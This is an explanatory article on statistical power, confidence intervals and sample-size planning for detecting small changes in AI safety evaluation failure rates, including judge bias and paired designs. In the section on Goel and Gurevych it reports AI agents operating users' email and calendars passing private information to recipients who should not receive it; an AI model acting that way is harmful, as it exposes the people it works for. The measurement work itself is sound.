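# Statistical power and measurement instruments for detecting small changes in AI safety evaluations

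## What does a safety evaluation score measure, and where does its noise come from?

A safety evaluation is a test that estimates how often an AI model does something its developer or an outside assessor wants to prevent, such as explaining how to make a weapon or deleting files without permission. Developers of large language models, which power chatbots and coding agents, run sets of these tests before a release and rerun them when they change a model. Most tests yield a single percentage. If that percentage differs between versions, either the model's behaviour has changed or the result has varied by chance, and telling the two apart is a statistical problem. Miller (2024) pointed out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that language-model evaluations are experiments, but that evaluation researchers had largely ignored what other sciences know about planning and analysing experiments.

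### From test items to a failure rate

To test whether a model refuses harmful requests, evaluators first choose a set of items. Each item is a single prompt or, for an agent (a model that acts through software tools), a whole task. The model attempts each item one or more times, and each attempt is called a run. A judge then labels each output as acceptable or as a failure. Human judges are slow and expensive, so the judge is usually another language model following written instructions, or a classifier trained for the job. The failure rate is the share of runs that the judge labels as failures. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) describes this sequence as typical and applies it to six models and the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test set, with only one run per model on each request.

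Evaluators use those 400 requests to estimate the rate across all requests of that kind, including ones nobody has written yet. Miller therefore treats the items as a random sample from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate that unlimited data would give.

Suppose a model makes one run on each of 500 items and fails 10 times, a failure rate of 2%. For yes-or-no scores, Miller gives the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of items. Here that is √(0.02 × 0.98/500), or about 0.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 2%, from 0.8% to 3.2%. Over many evaluations, about 95% of intervals built this way will contain the true rate. With only ten failures, the symmetrical interval is slightly off, and an exact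 binomial calculation gives roughly 1.0% to 3.6%. The true failure rate could therefore be half the measured rate or more than 1.5 times it. Many evaluations have fewer items than this example. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that commonly used safety datasets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that some papers use only 40.

### Why a second evaluation gives another number

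An evaluator who starts over might count 7 failures, or 14. The difference can come from the sampling of the model's outputs, the choice of test items, the judge, or the training run that produced the model.

Output sampling is the easiest source of noise to see. A language model computes probabilities for the next word or word fragment and picks one at random according to them. A setting called temperature controls how often it departs from the most likely choice. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, 876 harmful prompts 20 times each across four temperatures, and had a judge label each reply as refusal, partial help or full compliance. The label changed at least once on 32% of the prompts. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most likely option, reduces this variation but does not eliminate it, probably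 because graphics processors do not always round arithmetic the same way. At temperature zero, another small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave the same reply all five times to only 17.6% of the prompts. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* notes that when a model acts as an agent, its environment can also add randomness.

The choice of items adds what Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) calls the "luck of the draw". Miller separates it from output sampling with a standard identity. Write x for the model's own probability of failing on a given item, and σ² for the variance of a single outcome around that probability. Then, with one run per item,

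variance of the failure rate = (variance of x across items + average σ²) / n.

The first term comes from the choice of items and the second from randomness in the model's outputs. Suppose model A always fails on 2% of possible items and never on the rest, while model B fails on every item with probability 2%. On a fresh draw of 500 items, both scores have a standard error of 0.6 points. If the evaluator reruns the same 500 items, A's failure count stays the same while B's varies. A's consistency doesn't make its score precise, because a different 500 items might have included 5 or 15 that it fails on. Larsen's Llama falls between A and B, since 68% of prompts drew the same label all 20 times.

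Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two terms data noise and prediction noise, and criticises benchmark reports whose only measure of noise is the spread between reruns of one set of questions. For Model A that spread would be zero. Wang allows an exception when the aim is to measure performance on those specific questions, as in a driving test whose questions are public. This exception arguably covers a regression test against a fixed list of known attacks. Most safety evaluations fall outside it because future attackers won't be limited to the attacks tested.

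A language model that acts as judge also samples its outputs, and in Larsen's data the judge sometimes gave different labels to replies that were identical byte for byte. The judge's instructions matter much more. When Zhang rewrote them in twelve ways, keeping the definition of harm fixed, the measured failure rate of one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

Finally, training itself involves chance. A run starts from random numbers and takes its examples in a random order, so the same recipe, run twice, yields two different models. Researchers call these random choices the training seed. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared 150 small models built from 25 sets of training data, with several seeds for each. The data accounted for 49% of the variance in the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts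 written to get around a model's safety training. Repeating the initial training with a new seed accounted for 32%, and repeating the later safety training accounted for 19%. These shares are imprecise, since the interval for the first runs from 12% to 70%, and models of one billion parameters may not resemble frontier models. An evaluator deciding whether to release one particular model can ignore this source of noise, but a researcher who claims that a new training method makes models safer has to account for it.

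### Noise and bias

Noise is the part of the error that averages out over enough fresh draws, and bias is the part that remains. More data reduces noise only from the sources it samples again. Extra runs on the same items reduce only the noise from sampling outputs, while new items also reduce the noise from the choice of items. Neither reduces the error from a peculiar judge or an unlucky training seed. Reducing that error takes more judges or more training runs, respectively.

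*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that when an evaluator uses one judge with one set of instructions and computes the confidence interval from the items alone, adding items makes the interval less trustworthy. The interval narrows around a score already biased by the choice of judge, so it contains the true value less and less often. An evaluator who averages over many judges can treat each judge's quirks as noise, but with a single judge those quirks are in practice a bias, which no error bar on the score will show.

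Averaging over judges doesn't remove any mistakes they may all share. Messing distinguishes reliability (whether a repeat would give a similar number) from validity (whether the number measures the right thing) and notes that establishing validity requires an outside standard, such as human labels. Zhang likewise says that the disagreement among the twelve sets of instructions doesn't show which of them is correct.

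Biases also enter before the judge sees any response. Many evaluators set the temperature to zero because it makes results steadier. Yet a model that gives a harmful answer on 2% of runs at its normal setting may never give it at temperature zero, in which case the steadier results don't describe the model as people use it. In Miller's worked example of a true-or-false test, setting the temperature to zero is enough to move the average score from 67% to 75%. Testing only single prompts can also introduce a bias that adding more of them would not remove. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic has argued that such tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

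A constant bias is often tolerable when the goal is to detect change. A judge that is somewhat too strict with both versions of a model raises both failure rates, and much of the excess cancels out in the difference. But a bias that differs between versions can look like a real change. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 language models as safety judges and found that apologetic phrasing alone could skew their preferences by up to 98%. With such a judge, a patch that only taught a model to apologise more could look like a safety improvement. Judge bias also varies between models in practice. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million outputs and found disagreements that depended on which model had written the text, by up to 24%.

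### What it takes to notice a change

If the successor to the invented model with 10 failures in 500 runs fails 15 times in 500, the observed failure rate rises from 2% to 3%. The standard error of the difference combines the standard errors of the two rates, √(0.63² + 0.76²), and is about 1 point, as large as the difference itself. Two versions with identical true failure rates would produce a gap at least this wide in about three comparisons out of ten. By convention, a difference is statistically significant when that probability is below 5%, so this one is not.

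That convention limits false alarms, but a test can also miss a real change. Power is the probability that a test gives a statistically significant result when a change of a stated size exists. If the true failure rate rises by half, from 2% to 3%, an evaluation with 500 runs per version has a power of only about 17%.

The same calculation can be reversed to find the minimum detectable change, which is the smallest change that a design will detect with a stated power, conventionally 80%. With 500 runs per version and a starting failure rate of 2%, the new version would have to fail about 5.3% of the time, more than two and a half times the old rate. An evaluation with a standard error of only 0.6 points can therefore look precise and still have less than an 80% chance of detecting a smaller rise. All of these figures leave out noise from the judge and the training seed.

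### Why small changes matter

Developers report differences of this size. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 (a system card is a developer's description of a model and its test results) compares the model with its predecessor, Opus 5. The rate of harmless responses to single requests was "slightly lower", and the results on election integrity were also lower, but within the margin of error. Developers test minor updates too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) describes a long series of safety tests for an October update of two existing models. Such comparisons can lead to changes before release. According to a passage of the GPT-6.2 system card that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI adjusted where the model refuses high-risk requests after it saw regressions in jailbreak resistance.

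A shift that is small in percentage points can be large in proportion. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the appendix to an earlier Anthropic system card, gives Claude Mythos Preview a harmless response rate of 97.84%, 1.4 points below Claude Opus 4.6. Its failure rate is therefore about 2.2%, nearly triple Opus 4.6's 0.8%. The summary also lists changes to the test categories since previous cards, including a new category for illegal and controlled substances, so scores from different cards are partly based on different items.

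Small shifts can also add up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model goes through five stages of further training, and each adds 0.3 percentage points to a failure rate that began at 2%. The final rate is 3.5%. With 500 runs per version, each comparison with the previous stage has about a 6% chance of finding a significant difference, barely above the 5% expected by chance alone. Comparing the last version with the first raises that chance to about 30%, which is still low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a later Anthropic model, thezvi raises a related worry that each release modestly increases biological capabilities and that the assessment may not catch in advance the increase that matters.

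Small changes in a failure rate also matter when a model receives many requests. If users sent a model a million harmful requests a day (an invented figure), a failure rate of 2% would mean 20,000 harmful answers a day, and a rise of 0.1 percentage points would add 1,000 more. That rise is far too small for any evaluation described so far to detect. Determined users also try more than once. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability 2%, someone who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once; at 3% the chance is 78%. Real failures are unevenly spread across prompts. Among the prompts with which Larsen's four models complied at least once in 20 runs, the median expected number of attempts before the first success was two.

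## How many runs are needed to detect a change of a given size?

The number of runs an evaluation needs follows from the standard error of a difference. Suppose an evaluator tests the old and new versions of a model on n separate items each, with one run per item. If the true failure rates are p1 and p2, the standard error of the measured difference is

√([p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / n).

At the 5% level, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true change were exactly that large, the measured difference would fall short of the threshold half the time, so power would be only 50%. For 80% power the true change has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, because a normally distributed estimate comes out more than 0.84 standard errors too low only 20% of the time. The true change must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Squaring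 both sides and solving for n gives

n per model = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)².

The 7.85 is 2.80 squared, and it depends only on the risk of error that the evaluator accepts. It becomes 10.5 for 90% power and 6.2 for a one-sided test, which can detect an increase but not a decrease. The term in brackets is the sum of the two models' single-run variances. The denominator is the square of the change, so halving the change roughly quadruples n. The factor isn't exactly four because moving p2 also slightly alters the term in brackets.

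The table applies the formula to invented failure rates. A comparison needs twice the number shown, because both versions have to run.

| Failure rate | Change in points | Relative change | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1 | +100% | about 2,300 |
| 2% to 3% | 1 | +50% | about 3,800 |
| 2% to 4% | 2 | +100% | about 1,100 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | +20% | about 3,800 |
| 50% to 52% | 2 | +4% | about 9,800 |

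A change of one percentage point is easier to detect when the starting failure rate is low, because results vary less from run to run. At a failure rate of 2%, the variance per run is 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02. At 50%, it is 0.25, more than twelve times as large. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 runs per model, while detecting a rise from 50% to 51% would take about 39,000.

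For a fixed relative change, the order reverses, and n grows as the failure rate falls. This is because, at low rates, the bracket shrinks in proportion to the failure rate, while the denominator shrinks in proportion to the square of that rate. Detecting a rise of half the starting rate, such as from 10% to 15%, takes about 55 runs per model when the starting rate is 50%, 680 at 10%, 3,800 at 2% and 78,000 at 0.1%.

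Developers often describe improvements in relative terms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, says the most common claim in safety reports is a 50% reduction. To detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%, an evaluator needs about 4,700 runs per version. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, gives a power of roughly 15%.

The formula also works for scores that are not yes-or-no if the measured variances replace p(1 − p). *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats one pass of an agent over a whole benchmark as a single observation. The standard deviation of success rates between passes was typically 1.5 percentage points, so detecting a two-point improvement takes 9 passes per agent. By the same arithmetic, detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. These counts do not account for variation due to which tasks the benchmark contains.

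### Choosing the change to plan for

Evaluators often estimate the size of the change from a small pilot. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026), which studies tests of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, projects sample sizes from pilots of 100 instances. Detecting an 8.8-point gap for GLM-5.3 with 80% power would take about 400 instances. A 3.8-point gap for DeepSeek V4 Flash would take about 1,800, and a 1.6-point gap for GLM-5.2 more than 5,000.

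But a pilot of 100 measures the gap poorly. The 95% interval for GLM-5.3 ran from −1.5 to 19.1 points, and if the true gap were half the estimate, four times as many runs would be needed. It is safer to plan around the smallest change that would alter the decision, such as the smallest rise in failures that would stop a release, because that number doesn't depend on a noisy pilot.

The required sample size also depends on whether the evaluator has to measure both rates. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) calculates how many items it takes to show that a judge changes its verdicts more often than the 5% expected from a plain rerun. Detecting an excess of 5 points takes 185 items, and detecting an excess of 3 points takes 477. The calculation treats the 5% as a fixed number. If the evaluator had to estimate that rate on a separate group of items, the two-sample formula would require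 about 430 and 1,060 items in each group. A release threshold that a developer set in advance can be treated as fixed, but a predecessor's score of 2% is an estimate, so its noise belongs in the calculation even if the evaluation took place a year ago.

### The smallest change a given evaluation can detect

Usually the number of items is already settled, and the useful question is what they can detect. Rearranging the formula gives the minimum detectable change:

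p2 − p1 = 2.80 × √([p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / n).

Since p2 appears on both sides of the formula, the evaluator starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the answer stops changing. With 500 runs per version and a starting rate of 2%, setting p2 equal to p1 on the right-hand side gives a change of 2.5 points. Using the resulting 4.5% as p2 gives 3.1 points, and further rounds converge on 3.3 points. Stopping after the first round would make the evaluation look more sensitive than it is, because that round ignores the extra noise that comes with a higher failure rate.

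| Runs per version | Detectable rise from 2% | From 10% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.9 points | 14.7 points | 19.1 points |
| 500 | 3.3 points | 5.9 points | 8.8 points |
| 2,000 | 1.4 points | 2.8 points | 4.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points | 1.2 points | 2.0 points |

(Example figures. The entry for 100 runs at 2% is rough, since such an evaluation would produce only two failures on average.)

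Datasets usually contain 100 to 500 prompts, according to Beyer and colleagues. With one run per prompt, a model that fails 2% of the time would have to reach a failure rate between 5% and 12% before an evaluator could reliably detect the change. Detecting the gap between Claude Opus 4.6, which fails about 0.8% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, which fails about 2.2% of the time, would take a little under 1,200 runs per model.

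Few safety papers publish a minimum detectable change. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) is an exception. It tested 15 agents that operate a user's email, calendar and other applications, and recorded how often each one passed on private information that the recipient should not have received. Its power analysis gives a minimum detectable difference of 11.7 points for the main study, which used 117 scenarios, and 17.2 points for a test in a live interface, which used 50 scenarios.

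Those figures understate the smallest difference detectable between two agents. The standardised effect sizes behind them equal 2.80/√n, which is the formula for comparing one measured rate with a fixed one. For two measured rates, the formula is 2.80 × √(2/n). Starting from a leakage rate of about 65%, which reproduces the published numbers, the two-sample formula gives a detectable difference of about 16 points for 117 scenarios and 23 for 50. All the agents faced the same scenarios, so comparing them item by item could recover some of the lost precision. The main finding holds either way, since leakage ranged from 13.7% to 98.3%. But a developer would learn very little from using the same scenarios to check whether an update had raised leakage by five points.

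The formula also assumes that items are independent. Goel and Gurevych derived their 117 scenarios from 28 hand-written seeds, and variants of one seed probably tend to succeed or fail together. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of this kind of clustering on mathematics problems. The standard deviation of scores was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points with ten variants of each of ten templates.

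The standard correction multiplies the required n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per source and ρ is the correlation between items from the same source. This correlation was about 0.74 for the mathematics templates and about 0.03 for coding tasks from the same software repository, so the size of the correction depends heavily on what the items share. If ρ were 0.3 among the privacy scenarios (an invented value), 117 scenarios with about four per seed would carry as much information as about 60 independent ones.

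### How older benchmarks fared

Language researchers faced this problem before safety evaluations became common. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card, Henderson and colleagues examined GLUE, then a standard collection of language-understanding tests. For each test set, they estimated the smallest accuracy gain over the best existing model that a comparison would detect with 80% power, and compared it with the average gain claimed in published papers.

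The average claimed gain was too small to detect reliably on the three smallest test sets. It was 1.7 points on WNLI (147 items), where the smallest detectable gain was 5.3 points. It was 0.6 points on both MRPC (1,725 items) and SST-2 (1,821 items), where the smallest detectable gains were 1.6 and 1.0 points. The largest set, QQP (nearly 391,000 items), had an average claimed gain of 0.4 points and a smallest detectable gain of 0.1. Card and colleagues predicted that only 46% of the comparisons they collected had adequate power. Their estimates already account for both models answering the same items; for SST-2, the formula for independent samples gives 1.3 points instead of 1.0.

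Low power also distorts significant results, as Card and colleagues point out. In the earlier example of 500 runs per version and a true rise from 2% to 3%, a measured rise must be at least about 1.9 percentage points to be significant. Any evaluation that detects the change will therefore report a rise at least about 1.9 times the true one.

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* may report an overestimated gap for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The researchers ran 300 instances, far fewer than the 1,800 they had projected they would need, and found a gap of 6.0 points (p = 0.046). If the true gap was 3.8 points, as in the pilot, a test of that size had about 20% power, and only an overestimate could have reached significance. For GLM-5.3 they ran 1,000 instances, more than twice the projected requirement, and found a gap of 7.4 points, fairly close to the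 pilot's 8.8.

Card and colleagues recommend simulation for designs that no simple formula fits. The evaluator assumes a pair of true failure rates, generates thousands of artificial evaluations from them and applies the planned significance test to each. The power is the share of these evaluations that show a significant difference in the right direction. Card and colleagues advise against calculating power after the experiment from the observed difference, because that difference is as noisy as the result it is supposed to assess.

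### When the evaluation is small

Everything so far relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results follows an approximately normal distribution. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that this approximation fails for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items, usually making the error bars too narrow.

The trouble comes from estimating the standard error from the same few results. The expression √(p(1 − p)/n) goes to zero as the measured rate approaches 0% or 100%. If all runs have the same outcome, the interval has zero width, as though the rate were known exactly. If a few runs differ from the rest, the interval can extend below 0% or above 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found both problems when they computed intervals for real models on a 20-question tool-use benchmark and a 15-question mathematics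 competition.

One simulation study drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0% and 100%, generated 200 datasets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. At 100 items, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer items. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, were also too narrow.

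The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all possible rates, and it can be larger at the rates near zero that are common in safety evaluations. If the true failure rate is 2% and the evaluator makes 100 runs, a direct binomial calculation shows that the normal interval contains the true rate only about 87% of the time. In 13% of such evaluations the model never fails, and the interval collapses to zero. The interval's reliability therefore depends more on the expected number of failures than on the number of items, and at a low enough failure rate even a thousand items are too few.

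Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, contains every true rate that would be compatible with the observed result, and it calculates the standard error from that candidate rate instead of the observed one. For an observed rate p and z = 1.96, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

In the case of a 2% failure rate and 100 runs, it contains the true rate about 95% of the time.

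The Bayesian alternative starts from a prior, a distribution describing the evaluator's beliefs before seeing any data. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After k failures in n independent runs, the updated beliefs follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. The middle 95% of that distribution is the 95% interval.

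In Goel and Gurevych's live-interface test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got far enough to be scored in only 10 runs and leaked private information in 8 of them. The normal interval for the leak rate runs from 55% to 105%, although a rate cannot exceed 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 49% to 94%, and the Bayesian interval from 48% to 94%. In the larger text-based test, the same agent leaked in 54.5% of the runs in which it attempted the task. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals both include 54.5%, so ten runs are too few to establish that the live interface made leakage worse. Goel and Gurevych also caution against reading the live-interface result as a precise estimate.

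The Bayesian method had an advantage in the simulations because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that it assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions and found that it generally did no worse than the normal interval. But a uniform prior is implausible for a safety-trained model that rarely fails. After one failure in 50 runs, the method's average estimate is 3.8%, nearly double the observed 2%. The Wilson interval needs no prior, but it assumes independent items. For items that share a source, Bowyer and colleagues use a beta-binomial model, in which each source has its own failure rate. Only this method, of those they compared on such data, gave intervals with the right coverage at every size.

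Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran separate simulations and likewise warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. But he also found that a Bayesian method for comparing two models on the same items, apparently the one by Bowyer and colleagues, performs worse beyond about 125 items. That method draws random values from the prior and weights them by how well they fit the data, so a likely cause is that few draws fit well when there is a lot of data. The simple beta calculation doesn't have this problem. Arawjo's software doesn't report any statistics for fewer than 15 items.

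### A small comparison worked through

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator tests two versions of a model, each on a separate set of 50 items. The old version fails once and the new one fails six times, so the measured failure rate rises from 2% to 12%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, using the normal approximation, runs from 0.2 to 19.8 percentage points. Because this interval excludes zero, the evaluator would report a statistically significant increase in the failure rate.

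The difference narrowly misses significance under other methods. The hybrid score interval, which combines the Wilson limits of the two rates, runs from −0.6 to 21.9 points. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.11, which is the probability that chance alone would divide seven failures between the versions at least this unevenly, although Bowyer and colleagues note that this test is overly cautious with small samples. With uniform priors, the probability that the new version has the higher failure rate is 97%, but the 95% interval for the difference just includes zero.

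A 97% probability could well justify holding back a release while the evaluator collects more data, even though the result is not statistically significant. The planning formula would have shown beforehand that the comparison was too small, since detecting a rise from 2% to 12% takes about 100 runs per version. With 50 runs per version, the power is only about 50%.

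## Is it better to add items, repeat them, or compare models item by item?

The sample sizes so far are for tests in which each version of a model gets different items and attempts each one once. Giving both versions the same items is usually better and costs nothing extra. Whether to spend the rest of the budget on new items or on repeat runs depends on how much of the noise comes from the items, how much comes from the model's random outputs, and what an item costs.

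### Repeat runs

The identity in the first section, known as the law of total variance, splits the noise into a part from the items (the variance of x, the probability of failing on an item) and a part from the model's outputs (σ²). If the model makes K runs on each of n items, only the second part shrinks:

variance of the failure rate = (variance of x + σ²/K) / n.

Miller considers a case where x, the model's chance of answering an item correctly, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The variance of x is then 1/12, and σ², the average variance between runs of the same item, is 1/6. Compared with one run per item, two runs cut the total variance by a third, four by half, and six by five ninths. More runs can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of items.

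When the total number of runs is fixed, adding items always gives a smaller standard error than repeating them. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) shows this by writing the variance as (variance of x)/n + σ²/B, where B is the total number of runs, nK. Since B is fixed, only raising n reduces the variance. In the paper's example of 400 runs, 100 items with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 items with 40 runs each. The example assumes that items contribute five times as much variance as runs, a higher ratio than in any of the paper's experiments. At the lowest ratio in those experiments, about 0.44, the standard error would still be 61% lower.

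Repeating items can also lead researchers to count every run as an independent result, a mistake Miller warns against. Mustahsan and colleagues print a formula that makes this mistake. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 64 attempts at each of the 26 hardest questions in GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and it succeeded 6.6% of the time. Treating the 1,664 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, while calculating it from the 26 question averages gives 2.7. Their published interval, 1.0% to 12.2%, matches the second calculation, so the error seems to be confined to the printed formula.

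### The same items for both versions

A test set may happen to contain an unusual number of items that trip up both versions. If each version had its own items, this luck would distort the comparison. On shared items it affects both failure rates, and much of it cancels out in the difference:

variance of the difference = (variance of sA + variance of sB − 2 × covariance of xA and xB) / n.

Here sA and sB are the two versions' scores on an item, and their covariance is positive if the versions tend to fail on the same items. The randomness in one version's outputs is independent of the randomness in the other's, so pairing doesn't reduce that part of the noise.

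The gain from pairing therefore depends on how the failures are distributed across items. Pairing removes nearly all the noise if both versions always fail on the same 2% of items, but it doesn't help if both have a 2% chance of failing on every item, because then no item is harder than another.

When each item gives one yes-or-no result, the evidence for a difference between versions comes from the items on which they disagree. Suppose that in the earlier comparison of 10 failures with 15 in 500 runs, both versions attempted the same 500 items and failed eight of the same ones. Then only the old version failed two items, and only the new version failed seven. Comparing the versions item by item reduces the standard error of the difference from 1.0 to 0.6 percentage points. The sign test treats the nine disagreements as fair coin tosses, which would split at least as unevenly as seven to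 two with probability 0.18.

The difference is still not significant, and it would not be even if the two versions' failures overlapped as much as possible. If the new version failed on the same ten items as the old one and on five more, the p-value would be 0.06. At least six items must change in the same direction for the sign test to give a p-value below 0.05.

Pairing requires item-level results for both versions, so a developer who kept only the predecessor's total score can't do it. If the test categories have changed, only the shared items can be paired. Miller suggests reporting the correlation between two models' scores, which lets a reader calculate the paired standard error from the two separate standard errors.

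### A formula for planning

Miller's planning formula brings items, repeats and pairing together:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σA²/KA + σB²/KB) / δ².

- n is the number of items, which both versions attempt.
- δ is the smallest change that the evaluator wants to detect, written as a fraction (0.02 for two points).
- σA² and σB² are the average single-run variances of the two versions on a given item.
- KA and KB are the numbers of runs each version makes per item.
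- ω² is the variance of xA − xB across items. It is zero if the update changes the failure probability by the same amount everywhere, and large if some items become much safer and others much riskier.

The 7.85 again corresponds to 80% power at the 5% significance level. The table shows the formula's results for a change of two points, using invented values of 0.01 for ω² and 0.06 for both σA² and σB².

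| Runs per item | Items needed | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2,550 | about 2,550 |
| 2 | about 1,370 | about 2,750 |
| 4 | about 790 | about 3,140 |
| 10 | about 430 | about 4,300 |
| unlimited | about 200 | unlimited |

Repeating items reduces the number of items needed but increases the total number of runs. Running each item ten times instead of once cuts the number of items by five sixths but raises the number of runs by about 70%.

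Pairing and repeats also make each other more effective. Suppose both versions fail about 10% of the time, which gives a single-run variance of 0.09, with 0.06 from random outputs and 0.03 from differences between items. If each version gets separate items, 0.03 + 0.03 replaces ω², and the evaluation needs about 3,530 items per version with one run per item, or 1,410 with ten. Pairing saves 28% of the items with one run and 69% with ten, because the repeats have already removed most of the noise that pairing cannot reduce.

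The best number of repeats depends on what a new item costs. If writing and checking one costs c times as much as a single run, and both versions have the same σ², the total cost is lowest at

K = √(c × σ²/ω²).

In the example, if a new item costs as much as 20 runs, it is worth running each item about 11 times, or two or three times if it costs the same as one run. Handwritten prompts with short answers are closer to the first case, and agent tasks that run for hours may be closer to the second. An evaluator with a large stock of unused items has no reason to repeat any of them.

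Miller uses the formula to suggest that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions. That figure comes from an example with a three-point difference that uses token probabilities instead of sampled answers, which removes the output noise. With one sampled answer per question and otherwise the same assumptions, the formula gives about 3,900 questions.

### Estimating the two parts

To use the formula, an evaluator needs estimates of ω² and σ² from a pilot with at least two runs per item. The variance of the item averages overestimates the variation between items, because with K runs per item each average still contains 1/K of the output noise variance, which the evaluator has to subtract. When Wang skipped this correction with five runs per item on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the estimate of the paired between-item variance was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled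 problems. Adding items doesn't remove the bias, because it affects every item.

Wang also shows why evaluators should keep item-level results instead of comparing the total scores of several runs. In a simulation with 100 items and five runs each, estimates of the output noise based on total scores had about 500 times the variance of item-level estimates.

The same study measured both kinds of noise in more than 100,000 pairs of models. In most evaluations, the variance of a paired difference was close to p(1 − p), the single-run variance of one model with accuracy p. Testing the two models on separate sets of items would give about twice that variance, so as a rule of thumb, pairing halves the number of items needed. Detecting a change from 50% to 52% would take about 4,900 shared items instead of 9,800 per version.

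After pairing, output noise was usually larger than item noise, so averaging over repeats is worthwhile. Wang illustrates the combined gain from pairing and averaging on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. To be significant, a difference must be 11 points with neither method, 8 points with either one, and 2 to 4 points with both. Wang calls these minimum detectable differences, but they are only significance thresholds. For 80% power, the true differences must be roughly 16, 11, and 3 to 6 points.

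In the paper's comparison most like a test of a safety patch, Wang evaluated two versions of a coding model, trained from the same starting point, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The standard error due to the choice of problems was about a sixth of that due to output noise. With one run per problem, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training) raised it to 3.5. This is not quite the same as running one model repeatedly, because the checkpoints differ slightly.

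Closely related versions of a model should generally have a small ω², so repeats will probably help more when checking an update than when ranking unrelated models. But all of Wang's measurements come from tests of correctness, and nobody has tested how well these proportions hold for rare safety failures.

Mustahsan and colleagues measured the intraclass correlation, the share of a single-run score's variance that comes from differences between items. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 for two OpenAI models across the three difficulty levels of GAIA, and from 0.50 to 0.74 for eight models and set-ups on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining information from documents. Items therefore accounted for at least half the noise in most cases. This need not contradict Wang, because the figures describe one model's score on its own. Pairing cancels the difficulty that two models share, and output noise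 can then easily be the larger part of what remains.

Low intraclass correlations on GAIA also call for caution because the estimate depends on the number of runs per question. On the hardest level, GPT-4o's intraclass correlation fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues attribute the fall to regression to the mean, but the bias that Wang corrects for would produce a fall of about the same size.

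They also advise trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation rises too. That does not follow, because the correlation does not measure how far to trust a score. A model that always fails on the same 2% of items has an intraclass correlation of 1, and a model that fails on every item with probability 2% has a correlation of 0, but their standard errors are the same. The correlation is useful for deciding whether repeats would help.

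### Agents that do not repeat themselves

A small early difference in an agent's run can change everything it does afterwards. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports ten passes over SWE-bench Verified for each of twelve set-ups, which combine three models, two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools) and two temperature settings. Within each set-up, the best and worst passes were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. This gap exaggerates the usual variation, since the range of ten passes is typically about three standard deviations. With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single passes would differ by 1.7 points on average.

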